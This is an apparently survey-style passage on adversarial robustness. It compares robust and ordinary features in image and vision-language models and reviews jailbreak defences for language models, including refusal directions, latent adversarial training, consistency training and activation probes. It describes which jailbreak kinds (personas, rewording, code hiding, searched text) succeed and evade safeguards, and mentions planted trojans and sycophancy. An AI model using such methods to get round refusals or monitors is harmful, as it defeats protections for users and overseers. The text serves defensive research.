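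Here $X$ is a random image, and $I(X;g(X))$ is the mutual information between the image and its features. $X'$ is a random image after an attacker has moved it by at most ε, and the supremum corresponds to the attack that destroys the most information. If there are $K$ equally common classes, every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\varepsilon(h\circ g)\ge 1-\frac{I(X;g(X))-\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)+\log 2}{\log K}$$

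The left side is the share of images that $h$ gets wrong under the worst attack. The term $I(X;g(X))-\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)$ on the right is the information that survives an attack. The bound has the same form as Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a label from a message that carries little information.

With ten classes, $\log K$ is about 2.30. If 1.08 units of information survive, robust accuracy can be at most (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77%. If nothing survives, the formula still allows 30%, although guessing would give 10%, so the bound is loose for very fragile features. The bound requires equally common classes but otherwise holds for any distribution of images and any classifier that uses the features. Too little information limits robust accuracy, but plenty of information doesn't guarantee it. Mutual information includes everything the features reveal about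 an image, such as its background, so features can keep plenty of information under attack and still no longer reveal the class.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities for CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. In ordinary networks, the surviving information and the robust accuracy were both close to zero. Adversarially trained networks had about 50% robust accuracy, and their limits under the formula were about 75%. These limits are approximate because both the information and the worst attack had to be estimated. The researchers also used the networks' final class scores as the "features". This treats almost the whole network as the representation, so the check cannot show that the fault lies before the classifier.

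### Combining robust and ordinary parts

Another of their experiments separates the features from the classifier. Without using labels, they trained one representation to keep as much information as possible about ordinary images, and another to keep as much as possible under the worst attack. They then froze each representation and trained a small two-layer classifier on it, with or without adversarial training.

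| Features | Classifier training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.22% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 29.75% | 15.08% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 62.54% | 14.06% |
| Robust | Ordinary, stopped at its most robust | 51.59% | 27.53% |
| Robust | Adversarial | 52.34% | 31.52% |

Replacing only the features raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 14.06%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Adversarially training only the classifier gave similar robust accuracy but halved clean accuracy. When that classifier was linear, it reached only 10.28% under attack, about what it would score by always giving the same answer.

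Ordinary features could not support a good robust classifier. The classifier also matters, at least when the features are only moderately robust, because the same robust features gave robustness anywhere from 14.06% to 31.52% depending on how the classifier was trained.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, reset its last layers and retrained them on clean images only. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they retrained just the end of the network, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more of its 17 blocks.

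They then kept the features frozen and retrained the last layer for new tasks, again on clean images. The attack budget was 5/255 for the ImageNet features and 8/255 for all others.

| Source of the robust features | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | Same classes | 64.96% | 25.16% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | Other half | 58.48% | 15.86% |
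| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% |

With features from an ordinary network, robust accuracy was at most 0.01% on all of these tasks. Robust features therefore made a large difference, but much of the robustness was lost in the transfer to a new task. The 17.70% on CIFAR-10 is less than two fifths of the 45.84% that direct adversarial training achieves.

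Shafahi and colleagues also let the features change while the network learned CIFAR-10 from clean images, but penalised movement away from the robust CIFAR-100 features. Clean accuracy was 89.07% and robust accuracy 0.61% with almost no penalty, compared with 79.35% and 17.61% with a moderate one. Both runs used the same starting network and training images, so this is good evidence that robustness depended on keeping the robust features.

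Other researchers found a larger role for the last layer. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining only a robust network's last layer, a linear classifier, on clean images improved clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy by even more. The study concludes that the same features can be combined in more and less robust ways. This would make sense if adversarial training leaves some fragile features in place but trains the last layer to give them little weight. Retraining on clean images would remove the pressure to keep those weights small.

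The reverse experiment puts robust later layers on top of ordinary early ones. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found that this failed on CIFAR-10, while adversarially retraining only the early layers worked much better. On ImageNet the middle layers also mattered. Attacked images produced unusual activations after the first block of layers, and by the fourth block these hardly overlapped with the activations of clean images. Later layers then had to classify combinations of features that ordinary images don't produce.

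### New image encoders for vision-language models

The same swap is possible in much larger systems. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images. It passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which plays the part of the classifier. FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, replaces the encoder without retraining the language model. It fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images $x_a$ to minimise

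$$\big\|F_\theta(x_a)-F_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $F_\theta$ is the new encoder, $F_{\text{orig}}$ the original one and $x$ the clean image. The new features stay close to the ones the language model already knows how to read.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several encoders in an otherwise unchanged LLaVA. The paper's method, DAFT, adds a second objective that keeps attacked images close to their captions. TeCoA, the older method, trains on class labels. The caption scores measure similarity to captions that people wrote. The attacks had a budget of 2/255 and were computed through the whole model.

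| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 55.3% | 2.5% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 43.0% | 26.1% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 47.5% | 30.1% |

Replacing the encoder with a robust one raised the language model's accuracy on questions about attacked images from 2.5% to about 30%, even though the language model had never trained on such images. This is strong evidence that most of the original weakness lay in the encoder. The robust encoders also made the model worse on clean images, and attacks still greatly reduced its accuracy.

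The latest encoders do slightly better. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, penalise changes to CLIP's features mainly in directions that its text encoder treats as meaningful. With their encoder, LLaVA answered 69.26% of questions correctly on clean images from one standard dataset and 51.14% on attacked ones, compared with 67.86% and 50.74% with FARE. Making the encoder robust also works for text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes a robust version of CLIP's text encoder, which raised accuracy on news articles from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character.

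Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested whether a robust language model could make up for a fragile encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, they adversarially trained LLaVA's language model while leaving the original CLIP encoder frozen. Under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255, the scores for captions and questions were both zero. Performance on clean images also got much worse, with the caption score falling from 100.3 to 54.8. The training attacks had only half the test budget, so the result doesn't rule out some protection against weaker attacks.

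Malik and colleagues then used an encoder that had been adversarially trained on a very large set of web images and captions. With ordinary training of the language model, the caption score under the same attack was 41.6 and accuracy on questions was 25.9%. Adversarial training of the language model now helped, raising these to 43.5 and 30.2%. But when they let the encoder change during this training, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1. Adversarial training of the language model helped only when the encoder's features were already robust, and even then it added much less than the robust features had.

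### Attacks on the features themselves

If the features are at fault, we might expect attacks to transfer because different networks have similar internal features. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* by comparing attacks on a model's input with attacks directly on its internal activations.

Their theoretical example has two networks that compute exactly the same function. One has features $\phi(x)$ and weights $w$. The other has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel. An attack on the input therefore does the same harm to both. If an attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the features, the outputs change by

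$$w^\top\delta \quad\text{and}\quad w^\top Q\,\delta$$

The best attacks on the two networks are usually different. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on one network is as likely to help the other as to harm it, and its average effect there is zero. The typical size of that effect is $1/\sqrt H$ of the effect on the first network, or about 4% with 512 dimensions.

The experiments broadly agreed. Among ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, input attacks transferred well and attacks on internal layers mostly did not, though attacks on the first layer sometimes did. The input attacks used much larger budgets than the usual 8/255, so some may have transferred because they changed the image enough to mislead almost any classifier. Internal attacks on language models rarely transferred between separately developed models, but often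 transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same model. Activations on the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between fine-tuned versions, compared with less than 0.05 between separately developed models.

Image attacks on vision-language models fit the same pattern. Earlier work found that these attacks did not transfer between models, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because each model converts images into its own internal coordinates. When they applied an attack after that conversion, it could transfer.

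Separately trained models may still have the same features, stored along different axes. An attack on the raw activations would then fail only because the same list of numbers represents something different in each model. Some pairs of separately developed language models scored as high as 0.99 on a measure of similarity that ignores rotations. The failure of activation attacks to transfer is therefore compatible with the idea that input attacks transfer because models share feature geometry. The theoretical example also assumes that both networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why separately trained networks would make the same mistakes, which is where the two accounts differ.

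### What made the features robust

The swaps locate most of the weakness in the features, but finding the fault in $g$ does not establish its cause. The result seems to favour the representation account, although the robust features in these experiments all came from training on attacked images. A defender of the generalisation account can therefore say that the ordinary features are fragile because their training never covered such images, and that the last layer is not at fault because it only uses the features it receives.

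*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) shows in theory how both accounts could be right. It studies artificial images made by adding together a few hidden features. Ordinary pre-training can produce a network that mixes these features, which makes a classifier later trained on it fragile. If adversarial pre-training separates the features, the later classifier is robust without being trained on attacks. The weakness therefore comes from how the network encodes its features, as the superposition account holds, but changing the training data fixes it.

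Robust features can also fail to generalise. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a linear classifier keeps its answer $y$ on an image $x$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f_y(x)-f_j(x)|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

for every allowed perturbation $\delta$. Here $f_j$ is the score for class $j$, and $W_j$ is the list of weights that produces it. The features must move less than the distance to the nearest class boundary. How far they move depends on the image, so a representation can be stable for one kind of picture and unstable for another.

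In one experiment, researchers froze the features of a network adversarially trained on ImageNet and trained linear classifiers on them for three new tasks. The middle column of the table shows how far an attack moved the features on average. On ImageNet, the average was 1.27.

| New task | Clean accuracy | Movement of the features | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of scenes) | 91.2% | 2.75 | 85.3% |
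| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 15.7 | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 53.2 | 0% |

Clean accuracy was similar on all three tasks, but the features were robust only for photographs like those in their training data. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet's size makes them look quite different. The features themselves failed to generalise, much as the adversarially trained digit network lost its robustness when the background turned grey.

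Retraining the whole network on the new task had mixed effects. When Nern and colleagues trained the linear classifier first and then fine-tuned everything, robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 0% to 73.9%, but with features from CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 42.2% to 1.4%. Retraining on new images seems to help when the old features don't suit them and to do harm when the features were already robust.

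CLIP's original features failed under attack despite its huge and varied training set, so more ordinary data would probably not have made them robust. Adversarial training supplies attacked images and penalises fragile features in the same step, so changing the classifier afterwards cannot show which of the two made the features robust.

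## What defences of language models add

A language model has to both recognise that a request is harmful and refuse it. Researchers can measure these separately inside the model, which can help show which one failed. This is rarely possible with image classifiers, where a wrong label could mean that the network missed the object or that it detected the object but scored the classes badly.

The adversarial examples here are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it refuses when asked plainly. An attacker may reword the request, place it in a story, hide it in code or add text found by an automatic search. Attackers can write whatever they like, so they are not limited to small perturbations. A person or another model has to judge whether the request is still harmful and whether the reply answers it, so measured success rates depend partly on the judge.

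A jailbreak may succeed because refusal training does not extend to the new wording, even though the model still represents the request as harmful. This resembles the generalisation account. The new wording may instead prevent the model from representing the request as harmful, which resembles the representation account. The match is loose, because a model's internal representation of harm can also fail to generalise.

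### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the harmfulness and refusal signals in a model's activations. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and a few formatting tokens after the user's instruction mark its end. Removing these formatting tokens made models refuse harmful instructions much less often, so the researchers compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last formatting token.

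At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so a harmful instruction that the model answered lay near the harmful ones it refused. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same instruction lay near harmless ones it answered. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a direction for harmfulness at the first position and for refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

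*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also considers the objection that the model may have misjudged the harmful instructions it answered, and that the second grouping reflects this misjudgement. To test this, the researchers changed the activations directly while asking the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence than the unchanged "No", because a push towards refusing would not produce an agreeable word but might produce "No" as the start of a refusal.

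Jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a detector. It was 75% accurate on prompts that use persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. The missing-refusal explanation looks right for these attacks.

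This doesn't hold for every attack. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. It also measured the signals during the reply, using directions computed from harmful, harmless and refusing replies.

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
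| Giving the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona attack fits the missing-refusal explanation, and the code attack fits the missing-recognition one. The reworded requests are harder to interpret because the model answered them even though its refusal signal was active. Projection onto the refusal direction is therefore an imperfect predictor of what the model will do.

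Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. By then, though, its input also includes the harmful text it has written, so the signal in the reply does not show that the model had information about the harm when it began to answer.

### Training the two signals to appear together

If a model registers harm but doesn't refuse, linking the two signals should help. HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, does this with the loss

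$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

for each harmful prompt. Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, and $m$ is a target value. The loss reaches zero only when both similarities are at least $m$. On harmless prompts, training instead penalises any positive similarity. The same rules apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The model also trains on written refusals, and a further penalty keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

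The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B. The average also includes a fourth attack, based on nested fiction. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Rewording | Persuasion | Hidden in code | Average of four attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.0% | 65.5% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
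| Ordinary training on the same data | 4.7% | 3.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

Ordinary refusal training already stopped most of the rewording and persuasion attacks, so those results provide little evidence about whether linking the signals helps. HARC did, however, refuse far fewer harmless requests and perform better on code.

The training also made the harmfulness and refusal directions much more similar in the trained layers, and it moved persona and reworded prompts into the region occupied by plain harmful requests. Harmful requests hidden in code stayed near the harmless prompts, which Chua and colleagues explain by noting that the loss can only strengthen a signal that already exists. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate of code attacks fell much further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, possibly because larger models represent more of the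 hidden harm. None of the attacks was designed against HARC, so these are not adaptive evaluations.

### Attacking activations instead of inputs

A developer can't list every wording an attacker might try, so latent adversarial training attacks the model's internal activations during training instead. Researchers hope that many different inputs cause failures through similar internal states, and that those states are easier to find than the inputs.

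Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted version, which looks for any change that makes the model wrong. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The early layers $f$ turn the input $x_i$ into activations, PGD adds a change $\delta_i$ to them within the budget ε, and the later layers $g$ compute an answer from the result. Everything else works as in ordinary adversarial training. PGD may create activations that no real input could produce, so the researchers clipped the changed activations to the range seen in each batch.

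Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on failures that the training had not covered. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and planted eight trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong label. They then trained it for one pass on clean images with either ordinary or latent adversarial training, and tested it against 18 other kinds of image attack. They plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each method could reach and measured the area under the curve. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the networks saved during ordinary adversarial training were less robust to the new attacks than before.

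The advantage was much smaller for text. In detecting descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the equivalent measure by 1.1% more than training against changes to the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input). The test used misleading passages written by people, which neither method had seen in training. The researchers chose which layer to attack by comparing results across layers, which may make the method look better than it is. In some settings with a text-generating model, both kinds of adversarial training made a planted trojan stronger.

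Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the internal attacker a specific goal. For each harmful request they had a refusal $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$. The attacker now solves

$$\min_{\delta_i} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

so it looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the model then trains to refuse despite that change. The attack applies to four layers at once but only to the activations for the prompt, not those for the reply. Untargeted attacks worked about as well for some jailbreaks and much worse for others.

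The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The method in the last row combines targeted latent training with training against changes to the embeddings, so the gain cannot be attributed to latent training alone.

| Training | Rewording by another model | Attacker starts the reply | Text found by automatic search | Many examples plus searched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
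| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusal training with internal attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone made the model slightly worse at resisting reworded requests, but adding internal attacks to the training more than reversed this. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat a defence that trains on attack text found by search on all but one measure, using less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks by hand. They also estimate that, for some attacks, most of the successes their automatic judge counted may have been false, so the true success rates could be lower.

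A model can therefore become more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks without training on their wording. That counts against a simple version of the generalisation account, in which the model needs examples of every kind of wording. A defender of the account could reply that the training did extend coverage, but in the space of activations, because different wordings may produce similar activations. Lower jailbreak success rates fit this explanation and a change in the model's features equally well.

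### Training for the same answer to both wordings

Consistency training starts from the fact that the model already refuses the plain request. It teaches the model to treat the disguised version in the same way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. In the output version, the model answers the plain request, and training then teaches it to give that same answer to the disguised one. In the activation version, training minimises

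$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. The target comes from the original model with weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and doesn't change. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

The training data came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues disguised each request in several ways and kept the cases where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. On one set of new requests, output training reduced attack success against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. But the output-trained model answered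 only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% for the activation-trained model. The researchers included no examples to discourage unnecessary refusals.

The tests used new requests but mixed familiar and unfamiliar ways of disguising them, so a low average doesn't show how well the defence works against a new kind of attack.

A side experiment by Irpan and colleagues bears more directly on representations. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, in a small model, Gemma 3 4B. After the output training, the model's activations on the two versions of a prompt were further apart than before. A model can therefore learn to ignore a misleading cue without learning to represent the two prompts alike, so better behaviour alone is not evidence of a better representation.

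Training on fixed answers may encourage a model to memorise them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write its own reply $y$ to the disguised request $\tilde x$ at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request $x$ and scores each token of that reply. Training reduces

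$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the probabilities from the trained model and the frozen copy. If the trained model starts to comply, the frozen copy gives those words a low probability, $\delta_t$ is large, and training makes them less likely.

Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others, disguising both sets with the same automatic rewording method. Before training, these attacks succeeded 32 to 38% of the time against three models. After training, the success rate was at most 1% with the new method and at most 4% with the output version of Irpan and colleagues' method. Since only the requests were new, the experiment mainly tests whether refusal extends to new topics.

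They also trained a new attacker against each defended model, which is closer to the test that defeated the Go programs. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests against the undefended models. Against the two Qwen3 models, it succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests after the older training, and on 0% and 1% after the new training. The paper's abstract reports a less favourable result for the older method, an average defence rate of 87% across all three models. The new training did better than any Go defence, but the attacker was a fairly small language model trained for a fixed number of rounds, and nobody measured how much more effort would have broken the defence.

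Some of the older method's resistance may also have come from damage to the model. After training with the older method, the third model, gpt-oss-20b, scored below 10% on three general tests of ability and refused many harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability.

### Classifiers that read activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays unchanged. Training a probe resembles the fixed-features experiments on image networks. If a probe detects harm in prompts that the model answers, the activations contained the information needed to detect the harm, but the model did not act on it.

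Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. At each token it computes the probability of harm as

$$\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b)$$

where $\psi_t$ lists the activations from every layer, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and σ turns the score into a probability. Scores are smoothed over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a whole reply. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information about weapons, all from testers whose work had played no part in the training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe was nearly as good as a separate classifier built from a small language model, and its errors differed enough from that classifier's to make the two more effective together.

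The deployed system therefore uses both. Testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. That result shows how well the two work together, but the 1.4% figure is better evidence of what the activations contain. However, the probe could read the model's reply as well as the prompt, so it may have benefited from the late recognition of harm that Chua and colleagues describe.

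Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, removed that advantage by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that shared most of its words. They placed both in the same jailbreak and ended both with the same refusal, so only the request could reveal which example was harmful. This matters because a classifier that only counted words could already separate harmful from harmless examples fairly well on the 14 public safety datasets where they could check.

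In all five families of models, probes on larger models were less likely to give a harmless example a higher score than a harmful one. This held for jailbreaks as well as for the other five tasks. The models were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants that refuse requests. Information about harm inside a jailbreak therefore seems to come largely from general training on text, and probes can read it more easily in larger models. However, the test again used new requests in familiar jailbreaks.

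Probes can fail on unfamiliar inputs too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes usefully supplement other classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, but that changes in the distribution of inputs remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers. A probe trained on one kind of prompt can fail to find the right information in another kind, even when the model's activations contain it. In that case the representation is adequate, but the probe has failed to generalise.

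### What carries over to images

Linear probes on unchanged language models detect most jailbreaks, whereas the linear classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on ordinary image features failed under attack. But the probes were tested on fixed collections of jailbreaks, while Zhu and colleagues computed each attack against the classifier they were testing. An attacker who could optimise text against a probe's scores might evade it much more often.

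The tasks also differ, because image classifiers have no separate step like refusal. The finding that a language model can register harm and still answer therefore has no close equivalent in image classification. Requests hidden in code are more like image attacks, because they remove most of the internal signal, as pixel attacks do to the features of an ordinary network. Attacks that use automatic search to find text are the closest to image attacks in method, but Chua and colleagues did not measure them.

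Latent adversarial training is the only defence here that researchers also tested on images. In that experiment, Casper and colleagues added the perturbations just before the final pooling and classification, and the training still improved robustness to attacks on the pixels. This result fits the earlier evidence that the last layer has some influence on robustness, although the training could also change the features that layer receives.
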